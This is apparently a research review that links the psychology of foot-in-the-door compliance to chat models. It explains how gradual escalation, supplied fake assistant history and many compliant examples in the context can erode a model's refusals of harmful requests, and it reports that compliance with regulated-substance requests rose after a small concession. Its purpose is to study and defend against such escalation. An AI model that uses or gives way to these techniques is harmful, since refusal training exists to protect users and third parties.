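# Foot-in-the-door effects and self-consistency in language model compliance

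## The foot-in-the-door effect in people and the question it raises for chat models

The foot-in-the-door effect occurs when granting a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one. Social psychologists have studied it in people since 1966, mostly with modest favours such as answering a survey or signing a petition. The effect would be more worrying in chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a conversation can run to dozens of exchanges, and a user can work up to a harmful request gradually. Is a model that grants a mildly doubtful request early on more likely to grant a plainly harmful one later, which it would have refused as an opening message? If so, is the model's earlier concession responsible, or would the rest of the conversation have had the same result without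 it?

### What a chat model receives, and how researchers score compliance

A language model takes a text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Software randomly picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time. A chat model is a language model trained further to write the assistant's side of a conversation.

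Before each reply, the software around the model joins the whole conversation into one text. The text usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the service. The rest consists of user turns, which contain what the person typed, and assistant turns, each of which is one reply marked as written by the model. The model's context is everything it receives before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies.

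In an ordinary chat, an earlier reply can affect a later one only through the context. A person remembers having said yes, while a chat model receives its earlier yes as part of the conversation's text and processes that text anew. (Services do store intermediate results between replies, but only to save time, since the model would compute the same values again from the same text.) So anyone who controls the software can change the record by deleting an earlier reply, replacing it with a refusal, or inserting a reply that the model never wrote.

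Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A model trained only on raw text will readily continue almost anything, so developers train it further on example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. They usually then score the model's own replies and adjust it towards the better ones. This training shifts probabilities, so even a well-trained model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. The shift also depends on the context, which is the model's only input. If most of the training examples were single requests, the tendency to refuse may not hold at the end of a long exchange.

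Because replies vary in this way, experimenters run many trials and report a compliance rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the request asks. Human raters or a second language model usually judge which replies count. Flat refusals and full answers are easy to classify. It is harder to classify a reply that apologises and then gives half the answer, or one that agrees to help but contains nothing useful. Each study classifies such replies in its own way, so a 40% compliance rate may describe quite different behaviour in two different papers.

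Changes within a single study are safer to interpret. The baseline is the direct request, which is the target request sent with no earlier turns. If a model grants 20% of direct requests and 50% of the same requests after earlier turns, the rise is 30 percentage points. Psychologists adopted the same kind of comparison sixty years ago.

### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the technique in *Compliance without pressure* (1966), which reports two experiments in Palo Alto, California. For the first, they picked 156 women at random from the telephone directory and called them in the name of a consumers' group. The large request was to let five or six men into the woman's home for two hours to count and classify her household products. The women were divided into four groups, three of which had received another call three days earlier.

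| Group | Earlier call | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The caller asked her to answer a few survey questions, and put them to her if she agreed | 52.8% |
| Agree-only | The caller made the same request, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents | 33.3% |
| Familiarisation | The caller described the group and its survey and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
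| Control | None | 22% |

The two middle groups help separate the effect of doing the small favour from the effects of agreeing to it and of knowing the caller. A woman who has answered the survey has also spoken to the caller and heard of his organisation, so she may admit the men only because she already knows of the group. The familiarisation group had only that acquaintance, and its compliance rate was close to the control group's. The agree-only group consented to the survey but did not carry it out. Its rate was 11 points above the control group's, a difference of about four women in groups of fewer than forty, which could easily be chance. Only the women who had the chance to answer the survey complied at a clearly higher rate than the control group.

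About a third of the women in the performance and agree-only groups turned down the survey, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser still counted them. Excluding them would raise the rate in the performance group to roughly 79%, but the comparison would be unfair because the control group still includes women who would have refused a survey if asked. Counting only people who agreed to the first request selects for agreeable subjects, and studying only conversations in which a model has already conceded something creates the same bias.

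The famous second experiment varied how similar the two requests were. Experimenters went door to door with one of four small requests. They asked people either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition to the state's senators, and the topic was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, other experimenters, who did not know which request a household had received, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for a week or more. The small driving sign matched this request in both topic and task, the driving petition only in topic, the beauty sign only in task, and the beauty petition in neither.

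Of the residents first asked to display the small driving sign, 76% agreed to display the large one. The figure was about 47% in the three other groups and under 20% in a control group with no first visit. Agreement was therefore much higher when the two requests shared both topic and task, but sharing only one brought no visible gain over sharing neither. Even the unrelated petition raised agreement, which a change in people's views on road safety cannot explain. Loyalty to the first visitor cannot explain it either, since a different person made the second request.

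Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post for psychology teachers, points out that these numbers include everyone who received a small request, whether or not they granted it. Some textbook accounts say that nearly everyone agreed to the small request, but the 1966 paper gives no such figure and says only that the groups did not differ much. Strictly speaking, the yard-sign experiment therefore measures the effect of receiving a small request. We can only infer from it that granting the request matters, and the telephone experiment supports that inference better.

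### How large the effect is

Nobody has matched those results since. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the first two decades of experiments in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of .17 even under optimal conditions. If two groups are the same size and half of all the people agree to the larger request, a correlation of .17 means that about 58% agree after a small request and about 42% agree without one. On the same scale, the effect was about .3 in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment and more than .5 in the best group of the yard-sign experiment. The door-in-the-face effect, in which refusing a large request makes people readier to grant a small one, was about as weak, at .15.

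The conditions for the effect matter at least as much as its average size. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the request must be prosocial, meaning that it serves a good cause. The time between the two requests made no difference, but an incentive for the first request did. Experiments suggest that paying people for the small favour weakens the effect, leaving them not much more willing to do the large one.

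A year earlier, Beaman and colleagues had reviewed fifteen years of experiments and found an average gap of 4.4 days between the requests. Gaps of several days were still typical when Fern and colleagues published their synthesis in 1986. The pooled results also did not show a consistent relation between the size of the first request and the size of the effect, which is hard to reconcile with any theory on which a larger concession should have a larger effect.

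Jerry Burger's 1999 review began from the uneven results of foot-in-the-door experiments. He argued that a small request sets off several processes at once, some of which raise compliance, such as seeing oneself as helpful, and some of which lower it, such as resentment at feeling pushed. On this view, the effect in any one experiment depends on the balance of these processes, which is why some experiments find no effect or even a decrease.

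In the most direct recent check, *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and agreement in general had fallen. These results are weaker evidence against the effect than they may seem, because few people today would let half a dozen unknown men go through their cupboards after a phone call. When almost everyone refuses, an earlier favour can make little difference. Macmillan Learning suggests that an experiment that keeps the idea but updates the requests might be a better test. The effect in people seems to be real, but it is usually small and easily disappears.

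### Rival explanations and the tests they failed

Freedman and Fraser considered that the first request might work by involving people with the requester. Someone who has helped a caller once may feel a tie to him or his organisation and find it harder to refuse him again. If this were the only cause, the effect should disappear when a stranger makes the second request, and contact without any favour should produce at least part of it. The 1966 experiments gave little support to either prediction. William Crano and John Sivacek proposed a related explanation, that the thanks and smiles that follow a small favour reward people for helping and make them more likely to help again. The effect of these rewards could carry over to new requesters, so the yard-sign result does not rule out this explanation.

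Freedman and Fraser preferred an explanation based on self-image, in which someone who agrees to a request comes to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Daryl Bem soon generalized this idea as self-perception theory. According to Bem, people often work out their own attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at what they have done and under what circumstances. A person who has helped and can find no outside reason for it concludes that she is helpful, which makes her more likely to agree to the second request.

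Several predictions follow, and the indirect ones have held up well. An obvious outside reason for complying should undermine the inference. Payment does this, as does a first request from a disabled person, whom everyone feels obliged to help. Failing to comply should shift self-image in the opposite direction. Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested this by telephone. They asked some people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would do, and others to answer 50, which almost nobody would. They then asked both groups, and a control group that had received no earlier request, to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. People first asked to answer 8 questions agreed more often than the control group, and people first asked to answer 50 agreed less often.

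If a changed self-image causes the effect, the people whose self-image changes should be the ones who comply. This direct prediction has less support. Gorassini and Olson (1995), in *Does self-perception change explain the foot-in-the-door effect?*, tested it in two experiments. They asked students for a small favour, measured how helpful the students now considered themselves, and asked them to take part in a time-consuming study.

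Their manipulations changed self-image. Ratings rose when the favour met with social approval, and in the second experiment they fell when the students learned that everyone else was doing the favour too. But the ratings did not predict who went on to agree to the large request. Differences in self-image that existed before the experiment did predict agreement, as women rated themselves as more helpful than men did and also complied more. So the questionnaire measured something relevant to compliance, even though the change in self-image caused by the small favour did not predict it.

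Dillard (1990), in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He asked people to address envelopes for an environmental group, and one to three weeks later another experimenter either measured their attitude to the environment or asked them to spend hours building a hiking trail. Those who had agreed to address envelopes held more pro-environmental attitudes than a control group and agreed to the trail request more often. But different people answered the questionnaire and received the trail request, so the study doesn't show that the attitude produced the agreement. Dillard also varied how much people did at the first step, which should matter if they infer their attitudes from their behaviour. He concluded that people might still draw some kind of inference from their own actions, but he rejected the strict self-perception account.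 Dillard and colleagues had already called the theory seriously flawed on the basis of the meta-analysis.

By contrast, a study by Burger and Caldwell (2003) directly supported the theory, the only one Dariusz Dolinski knew of that had done so when he reviewed the question in 2009. Participants who received a dollar for signing a petition on homelessness saw themselves as less altruistic than those who signed for nothing, and fewer of them agreed to work on a food drive two days later. Participants whom the experimenters had described as helpful saw themselves as more altruistic, and more of them agreed to work on the food drive. Compliance rose and fell with self-image, as the theory requires.

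Differences between people could reconcile the two results. *Self-concept clarity and the foot-in-the-door procedure* reports the usual effect among people with a settled idea of who they are, and a reversed effect among people without one. A sample that mixes the two groups could show an effect in either direction, or none.

A deeper objection, from Dolinski's *People in a freezer* (2009), is that the classic account treats participants as if nothing happened to them between the two requests. He had twelve students record every request they received in a diary, and another twelve report theirs by text message. The diary group received 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them, while the text-message group received 11.8 and granted 62%.

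Over the average gap of 4.4 days, a person receives some 40 to 50 other requests and refuses perhaps ten or twenty. If each yes and each no changed a person's self-image, it would shift back and forth all week, but research finds that self-image is fairly stable. Two groups of twelve students are a small sample, but the argument depends only on the rough order of magnitude. One possible repair is to suppose that people make the inference when they hear the second request. On this version, a person faced with a demanding favour stops to think, recalls having voluntarily done something similar, and decides on that basis what sort of person she is.

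This repaired version is close to Robert Cialdini's account, which is based on commitment and consistency. People want to act consistently with their past behavior, so after agreeing to one request they feel some pressure to agree to similar ones, even if their self-image hasn't changed. If so, the effect should be strongest in people who care most about consistency. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured that preference with a questionnaire, then telephoned people and asked them to complete a 50-item survey, either immediately or after three quick questions about television. Among people with a strong preference for consistency, 66% agreed after the small request and 50% agreed without it. Among those with a weak preference, the figures were 68% and 71%.

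The pattern fits Cialdini's account, but the groups had only 50 to 69 people each. With groups of that size, a 16-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The agree-only women of 1966 are also a difficulty for the account, because their verbal commitment made little difference to what they did later.

A study with children is often cited in support of both self-perception and consistency. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) reasoned that the technique should fail with children under seven, who cannot yet infer their future behaviour from their past behaviour. Children first could give up one of six toy coupons for poor children. A day or two later, they could choose between playing with fun toys and sorting coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request had no effect on 5- and 6-year-olds, a nearly significant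 effect on 7- and 8-year-olds, and a clear effect on 10- and 11-year-olds. This pattern fits both theories, but it would also fit almost any theory in which a single good deed has to change some belief, since small children may not revise their beliefs after one incident. Robert Rittle, for example, holds that the deed changes beliefs about helping itself. In his experiment, people who had just helped a child at a vending machine hardly rated themselves as more altruistic, but they thought helping a stranger was less likely to lead to trouble.

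Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance would explain the foot-in-the-door effect by discomfort. People who act against their attitudes feel tension, and they commonly relieve it by changing the attitude to match the act. On this account, people agree to the second request because refusing would clash with having granted the first. The theory fits poorly, because displaying a tiny safe-driving sign goes against hardly anyone's attitudes and leaves no tension to relieve.

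A replication in 39 laboratories has also raised doubts about the theory's standard experiment. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, had participants write an essay against their own opinion, some with a free choice and some without. Dissonance theory implies that those with a choice should change their minds more, but the difference was not significant. Both groups did shift their attitudes compared with participants who wrote a neutral essay. Something about arguing against one's own opinion in writing seems to change attitudes, and it may have little to do with discomfort.

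None of these explanations accounts for everything. Consistency with remembered behavior is probably the best supported, partly because it assumes the least, only that people remember what they did and do more of the same.

### What a model could share with people, and what it lacks

That minimal account is also the easiest to apply to a chat model. It requires an earlier concession that is available when the second request arrives, and a tendency to continue as before. A model meets the first condition because its earlier reply is in the context, word for word, each time it writes, whereas people may forget a small favour or fail to connect it with the new request. The second is plausible because models learn from human writing, in which speakers mostly continue in the manner in which they began. The behaviour could arise whether or not a model has anything like a self-image or a wish to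 be consistent.

Dolinski's objection has little force for a chat model, because the model receives no other requests between one turn and the next, and so no refusal made elsewhere can offset the concession. If inferring present character from past behaviour is possible for a model at all, the conditions for it are better than they were for the residents of Palo Alto.

A model lacks lasting memory. Each new conversation starts with an empty record, so a concession from last week has no bearing on today's reply. Some services save notes from earlier chats, but they insert those notes into the new context as text. Freedman and Fraser's two-week gap therefore has no counterpart in a plain chat, where any effect should end with the conversation. It is also doubtful that the social side of the human effect carries over to models. A user's "thank you" may change the next reply, but evidence from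 people does not establish whether it works the way a smile does on a person.

Differences in setting make it hard to apply the human findings directly to chat models. In a typical chat, the same user makes both requests minutes apart, and a person is most likely to notice the pressure and resist it under these conditions. The nearest human parallel is the 1995 telephone survey, in which one caller made both requests without a pause. Across all participants, the small request raised agreement only from 62% to 67%. The human results cannot show whether a model lacks this resistance or has learned from refusal training to be wary of escalation.

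The nature of the request is an even bigger difference. In people, the effect seems to depend on a good cause, and nearly all the experiments escalate from a small kindness to a larger one. The worry about models is escalation towards harm, which their training pushes against. Someone who agrees to a small sign and then a large one comes to see herself as a better citizen, whereas a model that goes from a doubtful answer to a dangerous one is moving away from what its developer trained it to do. A correlation of .17 from surveys and food drives can't be used to estimate how often that will happen.

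The cause of a foot-in-the-door effect is easier to study in models than in people. Psychologists can't observe the same person in the same situation both after granting a favour and after refusing it, so they need separate groups and still argue over what the small request did. With a model, an experimenter can run the same conversation hundreds of times with the concession in place, and hundreds more with a refusal in its place, leaving every other word unchanged.

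## What conditioning on earlier replies implies

A chat model's earlier replies are part of its context, and the software produces every reply by the same procedure, so we can write an exact formula for how a later reply depends on an earlier one. The formula doesn't specify the strength or direction of this dependence, but it does limit what a model's "commitment" to an earlier answer could be.

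### From the conversation to the next reply

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it.

For whole conversations, the notation in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) is convenient. Write s for the system prompt, u₁, u₂, … for the user turns and a₁, a₂, … for the assistant turns. Before the model's reply at turn t, the context is

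Cₜ = (s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ),

and the software draws the reply aₜ from the distribution p(aₜ | Cₜ). If the reply consists of the tokens x₁ to xₘ, its probability is

p(aₜ | Cₜ) = p(x₁ | Cₜ) × p(x₂ | Cₜ, x₁) × … × p(xₘ | Cₜ, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁).

The model's own words appear in this product in two places. Its earlier replies are part of Cₜ, and the first tokens of the current reply affect all the later ones. A model that has just opened a reply with "Yes" is therefore in much the same position as one whose previous reply was a yes. This makes experiments on single long replies relevant to the foot-in-the-door question, especially because safety training seems to act mainly on a reply's first few tokens.

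A model has to recompute any commitment from the text. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chat model picks nothing at the start and gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits those answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. The exception is a model that writes the object down in hidden notes, but that commitment is also in the text.

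The formula also has no term for who wrote a₁. If an experimenter inserts the same reply the model would have written, the model computes the same probabilities for what comes next. Supplied history, meaning earlier replies or actions that an experimenter wrote and shows to the model as past events, can therefore affect the model as real history would.

Experimenters who write a model's earlier replies for it rarely match its style exactly. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that base models, which have been trained only on raw text, cannot recognise when they are generating text themselves, but that models can after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. A model that detects wording unlike its own might give a supplied concession less weight than one it wrote itself, so a weak result with supplied history does not prove that real concessions have a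 weak effect.

### An invented example with two types of assistant

One reason an earlier yes should make a later yes more probable comes from what models learn to predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these persist, working out who is speaking makes the rest of the text easier to predict. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model in a chat generates replies from a distribution over possible characters, rather than playing a single character chosen beforehand, and that this distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

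As an invented example, suppose a model's predictions allow for two types of assistant, permissive and strict, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 before the conversation starts. The permissive type grants small doubtful requests with probability 0.95 and large harmful ones with probability 0.8. For the strict type, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02. If the conversation opens with a large harmful request, the predicted compliance rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 9.8%.

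Now suppose the context shows that the assistant has granted one small request. The joint probability that the assistant is permissive and grants the request is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the joint probability that it is strict and grants the request is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant is permissive rises to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.45), about 17.4%, and predicted compliance with the large request rises to 15.6%. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

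| Earlier conversation | Probability of the permissive type | Predicted compliance with the large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.8% |
| One small request granted | 17.4% | 15.6% |
| Three small requests granted | 43.2% | 35.7% |
| One request granted that the strict type grants only 20% of the time | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| One request granted that both types always grant | 10% | 9.8% |
| One small request refused | 1.1% | 2.9% |

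Each ordinary concession multiplies the odds that the assistant is the permissive type by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, the ratio of the permissive type's rate of granting it to the strict type's. The size of the favour matters only through this ratio. One concession that a strict assistant would seldom make raises the odds almost as much as three that it makes half the time, and a favour that every assistant grants leaves them unchanged. Payment for the first favour may weaken the effect in people for the same reason.

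In the example, the model grants the first small request in 54.5% of conversations across both types. It complies with the large request in 15.6% of those conversations and 2.9% of the rest. The overall rate is 9.8%, the same as for the direct request. So asking for a small favour first sorts conversations by how likely the model is to comply, without raising compliance overall. Sorting can't explain the rise Freedman and Fraser found, because their compliance rate included the women who had turned down the survey.

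This balance no longer holds when an experimenter writes the concession into every conversation. Compliance is then 15.6% in all of them, because no conversations with a refusal remain to lower the average. The inference is mistaken in this case, since the experimenter's choice to write a concession is not evidence about the assistant, but the model receives the same text whoever wrote it. If a small request raises a model's compliance even when the average includes conversations where the model refused it, then either something besides this inference contributes or one of the example's assumptions is false.

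### The assumptions, and what post-training could change

Several of those assumptions are doubtful. The example allows only two types of assistant, and an assistant's type never changes during the conversation. Given the type, each reply is independent of the others, so one favour has no direct influence on the next. The example also assumes that the model updates exactly by Bayes' rule and that the user's requests provide no evidence. In a real chat, a string of doubtful questions might suggest a hostile user, or a professional setting in which such questions are normal. A model that had learned to refuse seemingly hostile users more often could comply less after a concession than before it.

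Post-training could change each of these numbers, most simply by lowering the prior probability of the permissive type. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, predicted compliance with the large request is 2.8% when it is made directly and 7.1% after three small concessions. Both rates are much lower and the effect is smaller in percentage points, but the concessions still multiply compliance by about two and a half. To remove the effect, training would have to make both types refuse the large request equally often, or make both grant the small one equally often, so that a concession carried no information.

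Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest statement of the idea that post-training works on a character. In their model, a language model first learns to simulate many personas, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming tasks also express a wish to harm people. Consistent with this, the broader change disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request is not a sign of malice. Similarly, granting a favour that everyone grants is not a sign of a permissive character.

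Those results concern changes to the model itself, so they support the example only by analogy. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the same work, notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially in 2025 and says that longer and more intensive post-training may make assistants less persona-like. If so, calculations about which character is speaking would describe newer models less well than older ones.

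### Testing the arithmetic on real models

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the context alone. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes it as re-weighting concepts the model already has, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) expressed this idea as an equation and tested it in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant said whether a given statement was something it would say. Every answer fitted a single unusual persona, such as a narcissist. They then measured the probability that the next answer would also fit that persona.

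In their equation, the log odds of the persona after N examples are b + γN^(1−α), where b is the starting value, γ is the weight of the first example, and α sets how quickly later examples lose weight. The invented example assumes α = 0, so every concession counts as much as the first, and the two types become equally probable between the third and fourth concessions. If α were 0.5, three concessions would raise predicted compliance to 21.7% instead of 35.7%, and the types would become equally probable between the eleventh and twelfth.

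Either way, the curve is S-shaped, changing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Bigelow and colleagues found this shape, and the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. They also shifted the model towards or away from a persona by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. This moved the log odds by a roughly constant amount regardless of the number of examples, as a change in the prior should. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that compliance with harmful requests also rises with the number of compliant examples in the context.

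The close fit supports the character story less than it seems to. The equation has four adjustable numbers, it describes averages better than single cases, and the experimenters supplied all the earlier answers. The equation also fitted a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn from examples that swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. A model that only picks up whatever rule the examples follow would produce the same curve.

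### Four accounts of why an earlier yes might matter

At least four processes could make a model more likely to comply after a concession. Which changes to the conversation would remove the effect depends on which process causes it.

The first explanation is pattern continuation. The context contains requests followed by compliant answers, so the most probable continuation is another compliant answer. On this account, the effect depends on how many such exchanges there are and how closely they resemble the new one in form. The earlier requests don't have to be questionable, so even warm-up turns, harmless questions an experimenter has the model answer before the target request, should have some effect.

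In the invented example, the concession is evidence that the assistant is lax, or that the conversation takes place somewhere with loose rules. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) investigates a related idea, that unusual behaviour in chat models comes from drift out of the Assistant character into other personas. If foot-in-the-door effects come from an inference about the kind of assistant or situation, a harmless favour should not affect compliance, while a doubtful favour on an unrelated topic should raise it. A good excuse for the concession should weaken the effect.

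An earlier reply can also affect compliance through the information it contains. An outline, a definition or a partial answer may make the larger task easier or the new request less ambiguous, without changing the model's readiness to do harm. If this explains the effect, the same information should work equally well when the user pastes it in, and a bare "yes" from the model should have no effect.

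Finally, the model might give weight to an earlier position because it is the model's own. This explanation is the closest to Cialdini's account of commitment in people. If it is right, presenting an earlier statement or action to the model as its own (self-attribution) should matter even when the words stay the same. The model's earlier refusals should also carry weight.

| Account | A harmless request granted first | A doubtful request granted first, on an unrelated topic | The same earlier words, attributed to someone else |
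|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern continuation | Raises compliance if the form is similar | Raises compliance if the form is similar | Weaker effect if the change breaks the pattern |
| Kind of assistant or situation | No effect | Raises compliance | Weaker effect, as evidence about the situation only |
| Information already given | No effect unless the answer is useful for the target | No effect | Same effect |
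| Own position | Little effect | Little effect unless the reply takes a general stand | No effect |

The accounts are compatible, and a real conversation may involve all of them. The information account can also predict the same behavior as the others, since a user who escalates step by step usually stays on one topic and builds on each answer. According to *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Russinovich and colleagues (2024) found that harmless earlier text raises the probability of a harmful continuation. An inference about the assistant can't explain this if every assistant would have written that text.

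### Repetition that feeds on itself

The plainest evidence for pattern continuation comes from a fault in text generation. When software always picks the most probable token, language models often write the same sentence over and over. To find the cause, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and measured the probability of each of its tokens on every repeat. They used a model with 750 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When the sentence had appeared once before, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. With further repeats, the probabilities kept rising almost without interruption until they reached a ceiling.

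The effect also appeared with strings of random tokens. Of the four accounts, only pattern continuation fits this result, because a random string expresses no position, carries almost no information, and has no author whose character a model could infer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces repetition to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. Imitation of human writing can't be the whole cause, because people hardly ever repeat a sentence immediately. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the text on which Xu and colleagues trained their model were immediate repeats. The model had learned to copy from context, which is usually useful, but it kept copying where a person would have stopped.

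Xu and colleagues also found that sentences with a high initial probability gained more from repetition. This complicates any test of the own-position account, because a model usually assigns a high probability to the text it generates. Its own replies could therefore have more influence than replies written by an experimenter, even if the model cannot tell who wrote them.

Copying a sentence is much simpler than granting a new request, and the model in these experiments had no refusal training to counter the pattern. But the experiments showed that training can weaken a self-reinforcing tendency. Xu and colleagues trained the model further on artificial texts full of repetition and penalised it whenever the probability of the repeated sentence failed to fall. The loops became rarer, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

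### Early mistakes and the errors that follow

A second group of studies concerns what models write after a wrong answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions, such as whether a number is prime, are hard to answer without working through several steps, but in more than 95% of cases the models said yes or no first and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right in about 40% of cases and GPT-4 in about 17%. In one example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no.

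Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models produced these claims to stay consistent with the opening answer, not out of ignorance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer made errors much rarer. However, about 95% of the wrong answers GPT-4 still gave contained claims that it could identify as false when asked separately.

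A wrong opening word is the closest parallel to a concession within a single reply, since it commits the model to a position that the rest of the text supports. But checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than finding the number's factors, so success on the check does not show that the model would have avoided the false claim without the wrong opening. Showing that requires changing the opening and leaving the rest alone.

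In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers from three chat models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so the early text does affect what follows. But replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. If the models could have produced the correct facts but failed to because of consistency with the first error, a true replacement should have helped more than a false one.

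The two results may differ because Zhang and colleagues chose problems that a model can check in small steps, while Sadi and colleagues asked about obscure facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) falls between the two. Across 18 models, in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 when it settled on another. This share rose with model size. How much the later text defends the wrong answer is a separate question, and *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve commitment, in which wrong statements in the context strengthen learned associations between particular sequences of words.

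Larger models seem to carry errors forward more. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint, Chakrabarti (2026) compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. An unsupported predecessor made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in a larger one. The difference is partly due to the models' baseline error rates. Even after a supported claim, 74% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported, which leaves little room for a higher ratio, compared with 29% of the larger model's. But the gap in percentage points also grows, from about 6 to about 21, so the trend is probably real. If it also applied to requests, more capable models would not automatically be less affected by their earlier replies, though factual errors are very different from harmful compliance.

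### Replacing earlier replies in ordinary conversations

The own-reply effect is the change in a model's behaviour caused by its own earlier replies when the rest of the conversation stays the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured something close to it on harmless tasks such as coding and arithmetic. Models often did worse when the user revealed the task piece by piece than when they received it all at once. Li and colleagues then replayed 2,973 of the piece-by-piece conversations with the same user turns, but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.027 on average. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with filler of the same length as the original replies, so the shorter context was not the reason for the improvement.

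The content of earlier replies affects later ones, but the average effect is small and unevenly distributed. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. More than half of the replacements changed nothing, yet almost 64% of the conversations contained at least one reply that, when replaced, improved the outcome. The 64% figure probably overstates the effect, because nearly any change to a failed conversation can only help, and each conversation had about six replies to try. Still, a single influential concession in a long conversation would fit these results better than a steady build-up across turns.

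Whether an earlier reply helps or hurts seems to depend on its content. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often did about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing those replies partly restored performance in multi-turn mathematics, perhaps because a premature answer had been interfering. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* distinguishes user turns that make sense alone from those that refer back to the model's replies, since discarding replies works only for the first kind.

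*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, gives an example of earlier replies that help. The experimenters gave models conversations in which GPT-5.5 had written both sides. On tasks with easily overlooked constraints, these conversations improved performance, but the benefit vanished when the experimenters removed the assistant's replies and kept the user's turns. The replies probably helped by restating the constraints more plainly. The models being tested had not written those replies, so the benefit came from the information in them and did not depend on who wrote them.

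## Does granting a small request raise compliance with a larger one?

In the largest experiment on this question, three chat models complied with 47% of direct requests for help in making a regulated substance, and with 83% when they had first answered an easier question of the same kind. The effect corresponds to a correlation of about .38, more than twice the .17 that psychologists found in people under optimal conditions. But the earlier exchange also gave the models a related question and a detailed answer, and either of these, rather than the act of conceding, might explain some or all of the rise.

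### The experiment on three reasoning models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The principles come from the work of Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. All three models ran with reasoning enabled, so they worked through the request in writing before replying. They are smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the results may not carry over to the larger ones.

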